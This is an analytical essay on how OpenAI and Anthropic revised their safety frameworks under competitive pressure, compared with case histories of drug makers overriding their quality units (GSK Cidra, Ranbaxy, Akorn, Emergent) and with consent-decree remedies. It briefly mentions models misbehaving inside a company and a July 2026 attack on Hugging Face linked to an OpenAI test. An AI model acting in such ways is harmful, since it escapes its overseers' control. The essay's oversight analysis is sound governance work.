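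The new text also lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Critical is the top level, for capabilities that create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are. OpenAI reasons that a dangerous model elsewhere raises the baseline risk and limits how much the company's own precautions can achieve.

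Requiring OpenAI to disclose the change publicly is valuable. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions, and the condition meant to prevent a race to the bottom is weak. If a rival's safeguards scored 2 out of 10 and OpenAI's scored 8, OpenAI could cut its own to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent such a cut, but once a dangerous model is on the market, almost any single addition to the danger can look small.

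An outside commentary from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the new structure more sensible and welcomes the framework's attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it argues that without a stated level of assurance for the safeguards, the document "isn't much of a commitment".

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and removed a clearer promise. The original, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next capability level.

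Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with careless competitors.

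Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its capability levels had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had played a part, according to Firstpost.

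Anthropic considered keeping the promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet. To its credit, it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely still believe the company broke its commitments. Anthropic says it already recognised when it wrote the first policy that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, so it could have made the promise conditional then.

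### Does pausing alone reduce risk?

Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the world may end up less safe. The least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on advanced models. OpenAI's clause about competitors rests on a related idea, that a company's own safeguards achieve less when a rival has none.

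For risks that come from people using a model, whether a pause reduces risk depends on what those people do during it. Suppose that, for the same amount of use, a careful company's model carries 2 units of risk and its rival's carries 6. If all the careful company's users switch to the rival during a pause, the risk rises from 2 to 6. If only a quarter switch and the rest wait, it falls to 1.5. In this example, pausing reduces risk as long as fewer than a third of users switch. A board that is told a pause would send users to a riskier rival can ask management to estimate how many would switch and how much riskier the rival's model is.

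The argument is much weaker for accidents inside the company. OpenAI could have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by not running the test, whatever its competitors were doing. The argument also creates a problem when every company uses it, because each company's decision to continue can become the others' evidence that pausing is pointless.

As a check on this, Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report behind a decision to go ahead if the comparison with other developers plays a major role in that decision. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, can approve the report themselves.

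### OpenAI's second rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its framework again. This time the company presented the change as a tightening. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. The company wanted the new framework to combine safeguards across training and deployment, because developing and testing such models internally had become more dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023, when many of its scenarios were still theoretical.

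The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it did not define that standard. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI therefore had to work out which safeguards would be sufficient while its most capable model was on hold.

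OpenAI slowed Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient under the existing framework. It released the model two days later. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence a company should have before continuing a major training run, and said that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

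The new safeguards may well have been strict. But a safety team is in a much weaker position if it negotiates a standard while a finished product is waiting than if it had agreed the standard a year earlier. Leaving the hardest part of a rule unwritten can have much the same effect as rewriting the rule under pressure.

### Telling honest revision from erosion

Someone judging a change to a safety rule can ask who proposed it, whether a pending release depended on it, and whether the company applied the old standard before changing it. The answers matter most when the change loosens the rule, because a company has little to gain from dishonestly tightening a rule in the middle of a release.

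A proposal to change the safety rules is more reassuring from evaluators who found that a test was measuring the wrong thing than from an executive with a launch date. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee decides. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, although the board can reverse the leadership's decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on paper because the people who propose a change can't approve it alone.

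Timing is usually easier for outsiders to check. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which it required for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The old version did not require protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state, and the new version extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

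Anthropic gave a plausible reason for the change. It was concerned about large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, which a trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. But it made this argument just before it had to meet the standard, and it didn't state in its changelog whether its security would have passed the earlier version. That is a warning sign, even if the new standard was the right one.

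The timing of the February 2026 change looks better. Anthropic feared having to pause while less careful rivals moved ahead, but said this had not yet happened and that it wanted to change the policy before reaching the higher levels. It had also carried out the ASL-3 requirements under the old policy, at what it called reasonable cost. However, outsiders could not see which models it was training at the time. Anthropic also withdrew the promise to pause before having to keep it, so nobody learned whether it would have paused.

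No release seems to have depended on OpenAI's clause about competitors either. OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini the day after it published the 2025 framework, but it had rated neither model as High, so it did not need the clause to release them. With Astra, OpenAI applied the existing framework before replacing it, although the gap in that framework makes this less reassuring.

A company can make these questions much easier to answer by judging the model awaiting release under the old rule, recording the result and starting to use the new rule with the next model. If the old rule would block a product that everyone considers harmless, a senior executive can override it openly and give reasons. The release is then recorded as an exception, rather than as the pass it would have been if the company had rewritten the rule first.

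The test can still miss slow erosion. A company that plans ahead can loosen a rule six months before releasing a model that would have broken it, and a head of safety who reports to the head of research may propose the change their boss wants. Frequent revisions also make the timing harder to judge. Anthropic lists three further versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between April and May 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. The company publishes marked-up copies showing the changes in many of these versions, but with a new one every few weeks, some will fall close to a release by chance.

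## How drug manufacturers' quality units were compromised

Federal law gives a drug manufacturer's quality unit the power to reject a batch, and the manufacturer cannot legally weaken that power because a shipment is due. Even so, some manufacturers have shipped contaminated, mixed-up and untested drugs for years. Prosecutors, courts and congressional staff obtained these companies' internal emails and reports, so the public knows far more about how their quality units failed than about any safety team at an AI company.

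### What the unit does with one batch

Suppose a plant makes 500,000 tablets, each meant to contain 10 mg of a heart drug. Production staff write down every step in a batch record, including which drums of powder they used, how long the mixer ran and who cleaned it. The quality unit checks the record for gaps and errors. It also has a sample of the tablets tested against the drug's specification, which might allow between 9.5 and 10.5 mg. One tablet in the sample contains 8.7 mg.

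The unit now has to find out why. The chemist may have used dirty glassware or a badly set instrument, in which case the tablets may be fine. If nobody can document a laboratory error, the company must investigate the production process. If investigators find, for example, that the mixer stopped early, they must check every other batch that went through it. After the investigation, the unit releases or rejects the batch.

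When a batch fails a test, laboratory error is the most convenient explanation, because the company can ship the batch and production doesn't have to stop a machine. A plant manager who wants the tablets out by Friday doesn't have to challenge the quality unit's power to reject the batch, as long as the investigators accept that dirty glassware caused the result.

### GlaxoSmithKline's plant at Cidra

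GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the British drug company, made about $5.5 billion worth of products a year at its plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico, and sold nearly all of them in the United States. In July 2002 the FDA sent the plant a warning letter, a public notice that lists significant violations and demands correction. The agency also told GSK it would not approve two new drugs made there, including the diabetes treatment Avandamet, until the company had answered the letter adequately and the FDA had inspected the plant again.

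GSK sent Cheryl Eckard, a manager in its global quality assurance department in North Carolina, to lead a repair team of more than 100 people. Her lawyers, Getnick & Getnick, set out her case against the company in the *Third Amended Complaint and Jury Demand* (2008). The complaint contains allegations rather than findings, and Eckard stood to gain a great deal of money if the case succeeded. But it gives dates, job titles and the contents of internal reports, many of which GSK could have checked against its own files.

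A week after Eckard took over the team, the plant's quality assurance manager briefed its senior managers on problems that the FDA had missed. The plant had filed at least seven reports with the FDA that year about customers who had found tablets of the wrong drug or strength in a bottle. Each time, the plant had assured the FDA that the mistake could not have happened there, although staff had found nine similar mix-ups inside the plant. It also had 283 overdue investigations and no programme for calibrating its laboratory instruments, so even a passing test result might be wrong.

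Eckard called GSK's vice president for quality in North America right after the meeting. She recommended that the company stop all shipments from Cidra, halt production for two weeks while it investigated, and tell the FDA about the mix-ups. She repeated this the next day to the senior vice president for global quality. In September she spoke to the head of North American manufacturing, whose overriding concern, she alleged, was getting the plant ready for the October inspection.

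Eckard could not stop a shipment, order a recall or report to the FDA for the company. According to the complaint, the heads of global quality and North American manufacturing made the final decisions on all three, and neither acted. Production was worth $5.5 billion a year, so a two-week halt would have cost GSK about $210 million of it. Admitting the reason for the halt could also have delayed the approval of Avandamet, which the FDA granted in October.

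If Eckard's account is right, GSK's quality staff had their own chain of command, leading to a senior executive who did not run the factories. Many people would recommend the same structure to an AI company. Through this separate reporting line, the executive heard about the mix-ups within a day, but was unwilling to give up the revenue and did not stop the shipments.

Getnick & Getnick alleged that the plant disbanded the repair teams as soon as Avandamet was approved. The plant's head of tablet production and packaging took over the remaining repairs, while Eckard kept an "oversight" role from North Carolina. She depended on his progress reports and discovered in February 2003 that he had repeatedly lied in them. Around the same time, GSK made him the plant's head of quality, which gave him the legal power to reject batches he had been responsible for producing a few weeks earlier.

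GSK had also promised the FDA that it would add 17 people to the quality unit. In January 2003 it reported hiring 23. It did not mention that many experienced staff had resigned and that the unit had therefore grown by fewer than 17. Anyone checking a similar promise about safety researchers should ask how many have left as well as how many have joined.

The complaint describes many investigations at Cidra that also settled on the convenient explanation, laboratory error, without proof. Tests often showed unexplained signals that could mean contamination, and investigators often attributed them to dirty glassware. Eckard argued that, with so many of these cases, an objective investigator would have started looking at the factory's air, water and machines. GSK's own consultants reviewed about 500 past investigations and disagreed with the plant's conclusions in at least 30. That is only about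 6%, but each of those investigations concerned a product that the plant had released.

In late 2002 the plant rejected several batches of Avandamet because some tablets were too strong and others too weak, so the power to reject a single batch still worked at least some of the time. But the mix-ups might affect any batch, because workers were reusing drums for different drugs without cleaning them properly. Solving that meant interrupting the whole plant. An AI company could have the same gap if its safety team can hold back one model but can't stop all releases when a fault turns up in the tests that every model goes through.

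In February 2003 Eckard took part in an internal audit that found that the same serious problems continued. She told her boss that she would not participate in a cover-up or attend any more meetings with the FDA about Cidra. On 2 April she sent a detailed memo to seven managers, and none of them replied. In May human resources offered her a redundancy package and, when she declined it, told her she had no choice.

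GSK was cutting jobs after a merger at the time. It had asked for volunteers to leave in March, and Eckard had briefly expressed interest before changing her mind. Her dismissal could therefore be explained on ordinary grounds, as could the reassignments at OpenAI, although few people would think the timing was a coincidence.

She kept trying from outside the company. GSK's chief executive and general counsel in Britain declined to speak to her. The compliance department listened, but she concluded it had too little authority to change anything. On 27 August 2003 she called the FDA's office in San Juan and talked for two to three hours.

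Later events support much of what she reported about the drugs. In June 2003, after she had left, GSK's headquarters quality staff audited Cidra and called for production of Kytril, an injected anti-nausea drug, to stop immediately because of contamination. US officials seized batches of Avandamet and the antidepressant Paxil CR in March 2005. GSK then signed a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce (Taylor, 2005, *GSK signs consent decree for Cidra plant*). The company eventually closed the plant.

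In October 2010 a GSK subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to releasing adulterated drugs, a category that under US law includes any drug made in breach of CGMP. The penalty was $150 million in the criminal case and $600 million in the civil one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million*. Prosecutors cited contamination, tablets that split apart and "longstanding problems of product mix-ups". Eckard received about $96 million. The plea dealt with the condition of the drugs, so it did not establish why her managers failed to act or why the company dismissed her.

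### Ranbaxy

Cidra's managers were accused of ignoring bad results. Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, often had no genuine results at all.

Ranbaxy made generic drugs, cheaper copies of brand-name medicines, and applying early to sell one could be very profitable. The first company to challenge a patent successfully got six months of exclusive sales in the United States. Eban (2013) reported in *Dirty medicine* that this company could charge up to 80% of the brand-name price during those months, but that the price fell to about 5% once other companies began selling the drug. Executives camped in the FDA's car park so that their companies could apply first.

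Drug applications have to include stability tests, which take months to do honestly. Staff store the drug in chambers that imitate different climates and test it at intervals to see how quickly it breaks down. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2012), Ranbaxy often reported results for three, six and nine months when it had done all the tests on the same day or within a few days of each other. Some batch records also carried the signatures or initials of employees who had not been at the plant on the dates shown.

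Those signatures were supposed to confirm that one person had carried out a manufacturing step and another had verified it. Somebody in the quality unit could have read such a record carefully and found nothing missing. To discover the fraud, they would have had to compare the record with something the production staff did not control, such as the gate log or the instrument's clock.

In February 2006, FDA inspectors found that the quality unit at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant lacked the staff and equipment for stability testing. Two years later, they found that the unit at the Dewas plant had not ensured that its own organisation and resources were adequate. The government's complaint does not describe quality staff objecting and being overruled. They may have objected privately, known about the fraud and gone along with it, or never found out.

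The best-documented objections at Ranbaxy came from its research and development department. In August 2004 the department's new head, Rajinder Kumar, asked Dinesh Thakur, who managed research information and projects, to find out how far the company's data could be trusted. Thakur assigned each of his project managers a region and had them compare Ranbaxy's manufacturing data with what the company had told regulators there.

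They had enough for a preliminary report after ten days. Of 163 Ranbaxy products approved in Brazil since 2000, the company had fully and accurately tested eight. In other countries it had submitted data that it had taken from different products or made up. Thakur told Eban that senior managers all knew about this. A former company official disputed part of his account, saying that management had ordered the investigation because it did not know about the problems.

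Late that year Kumar presented the findings to five members of the board's scientific committee, including the chairman and the chief executive, Brian Tempest. The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019), an extract from Eban's later book, adds that someone asked the company secretary, who normally kept the minutes, to leave the room. Kumar reported in his slides that data had been fabricated for "more than 200 products in more than 40 countries". He proposed withdrawing every compromised drug, repeating the suspect tests and telling regulators. He also said he would resign unless the company gave him full authority to put things right.

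According to Eban, the directors sat in silence, and only one, a scientist, seemed surprised by the findings. Kumar resigned within two days, after less than four months at the company. He later confirmed this account and said the chief executive and the board had shown no desire to fix the problems. Tempest declined to comment.

Ranbaxy withdrew seven HIV drugs from a World Health Organization (WHO) list that November and promised to test them again. An outside laboratory had carried out the suspect tests, so the company appeared to be dealing firmly with a bad contractor. Eban reported that executives had decided to disclose nothing else. In January a manager wrote, in an email copied to Tempest, that they had been "reasonably successful" in keeping the WHO from looking closely at the stability data.

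Reporting to the board is supposed to protect a safety function when management won't listen, but a fully informed board can still put revenue first. Kumar reached the board with his evidence intact and a specific plan. Neither helped, partly because the chief executive he was reporting on was in the room as a member of the committee.

Thakur stayed, but he had lost his protector. Three months after the presentation, the company's internal auditors began what they called a routine review of his department, which lasted ten weeks. The company then accused him of looking at pornography on his office computer. Thakur denied it and said his network administrator had found evidence that the IT department had planted the searches. He resigned in April 2005.

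If Thakur's account is correct, Ranbaxy's managers used internal audit, which the board relies on to check management, against someone who had exposed what they were hiding. The auditors may have believed the review was routine. But a company can choose whom to audit, and after ten weeks of questions about a department's books, everyone who works there will have learned that raising concerns can lead to an audit.

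Kathy Spreen, who ran clinical medicine and drug safety in Ranbaxy's US office, could not get the data she needed to check the company's drugs, much like an AI evaluator without access to the logs. The blood-concentration curves for two Ranbaxy drugs matched those of the brand-name versions almost perfectly, though real data vary even between two batches from the same plant. She asked her Indian colleagues for the underlying figures, which they kept promising to send but never did. When she asked for proof that an acne gel complied with CGMP, the head of global manufacturing offered her an "impressive looking" certificate. She resigned in June 2005, after trying for more than a year to persuade senior executives to follow the rules.

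In August 2005 Thakur began writing to regulators under a false name. FDA inspectors had found nothing wrong at Paonta Sahib in December 2004. When they returned in February 2006, they knew what to look for, and they found that staff routinely threw away raw data and that the stability chambers were full of samples with no logbook to identify them.

Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felony charges in May 2013, according to *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013), a summary of the case by the law firm Skadden. The company paid $150 million to resolve the criminal charges and $350 million to settle the civil claims. Prosecutors charged no executives. Getnick & Getnick's *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations* notes that the company had kept selling one acne drug for thirteen months after the drug failed a stability test. The whistleblower, Dinesh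 Thakur, received about $48.6 million, according to Gaffney's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever* (2013).

In 2008 Malvinder Singh, who had succeeded Tempest as chief executive, sold his family's stake in Ranbaxy to the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo, which later claimed that he had hidden Kumar's report from it. *Daiichi Sankyo Company Limited vs Malvinder Mohan Singh And Ors* (Nath, 2018), a Delhi High Court judgment, sets out the arbitrators' decision. Two of the three found beyond reasonable doubt that Singh and two associates had deliberately concealed the report and misled Daiichi about the seriousness of the US investigations, while the third dissented. Singh's side had argued that the investigations were public knowledge and that the report was not material.

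### Akorn and Emergent

Many accusations go untested when a case settles, but those against Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, went to trial. In April 2017, Akorn agreed to sell itself to the German company Fresenius for about $4.3 billion. Fresenius then received anonymous letters alleging that Akorn's data were unreliable. It investigated and pulled out, and Akorn sued to force the sale. The Delaware Court of Chancery heard witnesses from both companies and ruled for Fresenius in October 2018.

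The court found widespread failures in how Akorn kept and protected its test data. An outside consultant had warned the company about basic weaknesses in 2016, and Akorn had not fixed many of them. After signing the merger agreement, it cancelled regular internal audits at several sites and replaced them with narrower checks on whether staff had dealt with earlier findings. Such checks are cheaper, but also much less likely to uncover new problems while a buyer is examining the company.

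In August 2017, Akorn sent the FDA a response about azithromycin, an antibiotic, that relied on fabricated test data. The head of quality, who had the most direct responsibility for preventing this, had the company send it, and the court found that he knew about the fabrication. Giving the quality unit more authority would have achieved little here, because he would have been the one exercising it. The court put the cost of Akorn's regulatory failures at about $900 million, roughly a fifth of the company's value in its planned sale. The sale fell through, and Akorn filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

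Akorn's case is also unusual because a buyer enforced the standard. The FDA had not shut the company down, but the buyer had billions of dollars at stake and paid lawyers and technical experts to look through the records. They found problems that routine oversight had missed.

At Emergent BioSolutions, the pressure came from the pandemic. In 2020 the US government agreed to pay the company $628 million, largely to reserve manufacturing capacity for Covid-19 vaccines. Emergent's Baltimore plant made the ingredients for Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's vaccines. In March 2021 the public learned that material from one vaccine had contaminated a batch of the other, enough for up to 15 million doses.

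In May 2022, staff of two House of Representatives committees reported that quality problems at Emergent had led to the destruction of almost 400 million doses' worth of vaccine. In emails from 2020, quality staff had warned that the plant was making batches before it fully complied with the rules. The investigators also blamed inexperienced workers and high turnover. The government had ended Emergent's contract in November 2021.

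Emergent's quality staff tagged containers of vaccine to show that nobody could release them until an investigation was over. According to the congressional staff, employees removed some of these tags before an FDA visit in February 2021 so that the inspectors would not ask about them. The containers stayed on hold in the company's records, so no vaccine was released, but removing the tags hid from the FDA that Emergent's own staff had doubts about the vaccine.

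The congressional staff were making a case against Emergent and chose which emails to publish, so their report deserves less weight than the Akorn judgment. Still, it suggests that pressure to ship doesn't always come from greed. Everybody involved wanted vaccines quickly, and for good reason. A quality manager who asked for a month's delay in the winter of 2020 would have had to argue against people who could point to thousands of deaths a day.

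### Units that nobody needed to overrule

A quality unit can miss contamination for years without anyone interfering with it. It may have too few staff, its staff may not know how to investigate, or it may barely exist. Ranbaxy's US business had no working patient-safety department until 2005, and complaints piled up in boxes. Such failures are serious, but they involve a loss of independence only if someone with an interest in shipping the product interfered with the unit's work.

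Recent enforcement often leaves open how a quality unit was compromised. On 30 April 2026 the FDA wrote to the chief executive of Becton Dickinson about its subsidiary CareFusion 213, which makes sterile drug products in El Paso, Texas. *Warning Letter 320-26-72* (2026) describes more than 2,500 customer complaints since September 2023, including reports of foreign particles, suspected mould and broken seals. The plant's own investigators had repeatedly failed to find a cause or to check other batches that might have the same fault. In one case of black specks, they wrote that the company had opened a project to investigate further, but the FDA found no evidence that the project had started.

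The plant also had a flaw in how it checked its sterilisers. Staff test a steriliser by putting in a sample with a known number of tough bacterial spores and seeing whether anything grows afterwards. CareFusion prepared its own samples and had not counted the spores since it approved the method in 2015. If nothing grew, the steriliser might have killed all the spores, or the sample might have contained too few to begin with. People who test AI models can make a similar mistake if they treat a model as safe when it failed to do something dangerous only because the test was broken.

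A quality unit can be compromised without pressure from management. Under the heading "Quality Unit Authority", the FDA wrote that a manufacturer's quality unit "is not fully exercising its authority and/or responsibilities". This could mean that managers prevented the unit from using its authority, or that the unit had enough authority but did its job badly. The FDA demanded that the unit be given appropriate authority and sufficient resources, but it did not describe anyone overruling the unit.

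The plant's history does suggest that the executives were responsible. The FDA had criticised its investigations in 2016 and its laboratory controls in 2023, and concluded that management oversight was inadequate. A company that still has the problem after nine years of similar criticism has at least decided that other things matter more. But this kind of neglect can leave a quality unit short of resources even if nobody has ever challenged its judgement.

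CareFusion told the FDA that it had rewritten its procedures, trained its investigators and hired a consultant. Those steps could work well if the investigators had not known how to do the job, but training would be close to useless if they had known how and had learned to stop asking questions. The FDA warned that new procedures and training would not be enough by themselves.

The clearest evidence that a company overruled its quality unit is a written objection from before the failure. In August 2002, Eckard recommended that shipping stop, and Emergent's quality staff sent their warnings before the contamination was discovered. Where there is no such document, the unit may have been incompetent or afraid to write anything down. An outsider can start to tell which by asking whether the unit has ever stopped something expensive, and what happened afterwards to the person who stopped it.

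### The cases side by side

The table includes people outside the quality unit who tried to check quality, because they made some of the best-documented objections. Most entries for Cidra and several for Ranbaxy rely on accounts from people who later received large whistleblower awards.

| Case | Overruled | Starved | Kept uninformed | Complicit | Punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cidra | Executives did not act on Eckard's call for a halt (alleged) | Resignations offset much of the promised hiring (alleged) | Eckard received false progress reports (alleged) | Quality managers joined in misleading the FDA (alleged) | GSK dismissed Eckard; she linked it to her objections |
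| Ranbaxy | The board committee did not back Kumar's plan (his account) | The quality unit lacked staff and equipment for stability tests (FDA inspection) | Spreen never got the underlying data (her account) | Unclear for the quality unit | Auditors spent ten weeks in Thakur's department (his account) |
| Akorn | Not the main problem | Known weaknesses went unrepaired (court finding) | Narrower audits made new findings less likely (court finding on the audits) | The head of quality used fabricated data (court finding) | Not established |
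| Emergent | Production went on despite quality warnings (congressional staff) | Inexperienced workers and high turnover (congressional staff) | Employees hid holds from FDA inspectors (congressional staff) | Unclear who in quality knew about the tags | Not established |
| CareFusion 213 | No public evidence | Possible, since the FDA demanded sufficient resources | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |

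These weaknesses tend to occur together. At Cidra, Eckard's managers could ignore her more easily once she depended on someone else's progress reports, and the quality unit was losing the experienced people who might have backed her up. If a company fixes only one weakness, another may have much the same effect. Giving Eckard the power to stop shipments would have helped in August 2002, when she had the facts, but by that winter she was relying on reports she later found to be false.

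### Failures that nobody caught

These cases don't establish a rate of failure, because enforcement records include only companies that were caught, and the chance of being caught was often low. Eban cites a government finding that regulators inspected 11% of foreign drug plants in 2009, against 40% of domestic ones. Inspections could also miss failures, as the clean result at Paonta Sahib in December 2004 shows. Nobody knows what share of serious failures investigators catch. Twenty known cases would imply 40 in total if they catch half, but 400 if they catch one in twenty.

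The cases that were caught are probably also unusual. Eckard and Thakur were persistent, kept detailed records and eventually found lawyers. A quality manager who gave up after the first unanswered memo would not appear in any court file, and neither would a unit that yielded to pressure to release a batch that happened to be harmless. Court records therefore overrepresent large frauds and determined witnesses, and may miss quieter failures, in which a unit slowly learns which findings are welcome.

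Court files also rarely mention the cases where a quality unit succeeded. When a head of quality rejects a batch and the plant manager reluctantly discards it, no prosecutor gets involved. This probably happens often, but without records of these cases we can't tell how much protection the legal veto gives, or whether units that report to production give way more often than units that don't.

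## What regulators ordered at drug manufacturers, and whether it worked

When a drug manufacturer keeps ignoring warnings, the US government can take it to court. Many of these cases end in a consent decree, in which the company admits no wrongdoing but accepts terms that a judge can enforce. The terms often change the company's internal checks, such as who may stop a product and who is told about a dispute, and set what the company pays if it misses a deadline.

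Two other remedies target the same weaknesses. US health officials sign corporate integrity agreements with companies that have settled fraud allegations, and some laws make a named person answerable for a product. Regulators usually impose several remedies at once, on companies already in crisis, so it is hard to tell which ones worked.

### Outside approval before shipping

In January 2012, Ranbaxy signed a consent decree that barred it from making drugs for the US market at its Paonta Sahib and Dewas plants until it had hired an independent expert to inspect them (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction*, 2012). The expert had to certify to the FDA that the company had corrected every manufacturing violation that anyone had brought to its attention since August 2003. The FDA could then inspect the plants itself. Ranbaxy could resume shipping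 only after the agency notified it in writing that the plants appeared to comply, and silence from the FDA did not count as notice.

The plants therefore stayed shut by default, which gave Ranbaxy a reason to supply the evidence.

Ranbaxy chose and paid the expert, which created a conflict of interest. To limit it, the decree required the expert's contract to include a duty to tell the FDA within 15 days about any dispute with the company over the scope, conduct or findings of the review. The expert also had to meet the FDA without Ranbaxy present whenever the expert or the FDA wanted to. Suppose the expert asked for the plant's gate log, to check whether the people who signed the batch records were there that day, and the plant manager refused. Letting the matter drop to keep the client would breach the expert's contract.

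A second expert examined the data in Ranbaxy's drug applications. This expert had to interview current employees, try to find former ones, and identify which managers had been in charge when the false data appeared and whether they still had influence. If Ranbaxy identified someone who had knowingly directed or condoned the fraud, it had 30 days to remove that person from any position of authority over FDA-regulated matters. The expert sent reports to the FDA and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften them first.

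Schering-Plough's 2002 decree used outside approval more narrowly, to stop staff from explaining away failed tests. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction*, a batch linked to a failed laboratory test could not leave the plant until an outside expert certified that the investigation met federal rules. A chemist could still blame dirty glassware for a failed test, but had to convince someone who didn't work for the plant manager. Every month, the expert also searched the plant's log of irregularities for any that staff should have investigated but hadn't.

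Genzyme, which made drugs for rare diseases, accepted a third version in 2010. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* required an outside expert to read the production records of each batch of the drugs that Genzyme could still sell. The expert had to report any problems that the company's quality staff had missed. Genzyme's head of quality then decided whether to release the batch and told the FDA in writing. The head of quality still made the decision, but had better information and knew that the FDA would learn of it. The expert's reports also showed how well the internal unit was working. If the expert found fewer missed problems over time, the unit had probably improved, although the expert might also have become less attentive.

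Reading records does little against forgeries like Ranbaxy's, which is why its decree added interviews and audits of the underlying data.

### Getting bad news past managers

Ranbaxy also had to set up an Office of Data Reliability in the United States. The office audited every application from any of the company's plants before it went to the FDA. The chief data reliability officer, who headed the office, could block a submission and had to certify each application personally. The officer reported to the board in person at least once a year, and also at the next board meeting after finding a false statement.

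The officer reported to the managing director, who also ran the business. Such a reporting line may achieve little, as Rajinder Kumar's failed appeal to the chief executive and board committee in 2004 shows. The decree also required that the FDA be told within five days if the officer recommended dismissing an employee or withdrawing an application, so the managing director could still refuse the recommendation but could no longer keep it secret.

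The same officer ran a telephone line that employees could use to report violations, anonymously if they wished. The officer had to log each report and what the company did about it, and the FDA could request this information. An employee in Dinesh Thakur's position could have reported to someone other than the managers he was accusing. But the officer still worked for the company, and the company might identify an anonymous caller who described a document that only three people had seen.

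At Schering-Plough, at least four full-time monitors worked in the factories for three years or more. They reported to the head of quality and sent their findings each month to the chief executive, the head of quality and the head of technical operations at the same time. This arrangement would have helped Cheryl Eckard at Cidra, who depended on progress reports from the man whose repairs she oversaw. Another expert had to assess whether the quality units had enough qualified people, and the chief executive had to send that assessment to the FDA with a plan for acting on it. A company can easily understaff a quality unit when only its own executives see the figures.

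### Making delay expensive

The decrees also put a price on missing a deadline.

| Company and year | Paid at the start | Cost of missing deadlines or breaking terms | What the company could keep selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott, 1999 | $100 million | $15,000 a day for each manufacturing process, up to $10 million; 16% of proceeds from medically necessary tests still not compliant after a year | About 50 medically necessary devices |
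| Schering-Plough, 2002 | $500 million | $15,000 per business day, then 24.6% of net sales of drugs that lacked certification | Medically necessary drugs, and others that passed an outside review |
| Genzyme, 2010 | $175 million | $15,000 per business day for each affected drug; 18.5% of certain revenue after final deadlines | Four drugs made at the plant |
| McNeil, 2011 | None announced | $15,000 a day plus $15,000 per violation, up to $10 million a year | Drugs from two of three plants |
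| Ranbaxy, 2012 | None in the decree | As McNeil, plus up to $3 million for each false statement in an application | Drugs from plants outside the decree |

The standard charge stayed at $15,000 per business day from 1999 to 2012, which is small for a large company. Suppose Schering-Plough had a drug with sales of $100 million a year and missed a deadline for proving that it could make the drug reliably. A year's delay would cost about $3.75 million at the daily rate, compared with $24.6 million at 24.6% of sales. A charge based on sales is highest for the drugs that the company has most to gain from continuing to sell.

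Even the higher charge might not be enough, because a company that keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales as profit still makes 35 cents after paying it. Schering-Plough's decree therefore also required the company to stop making any drug that an expert still had not certified six months after its scheduled date, unless the drug was medically necessary or the FDA agreed to an extension.

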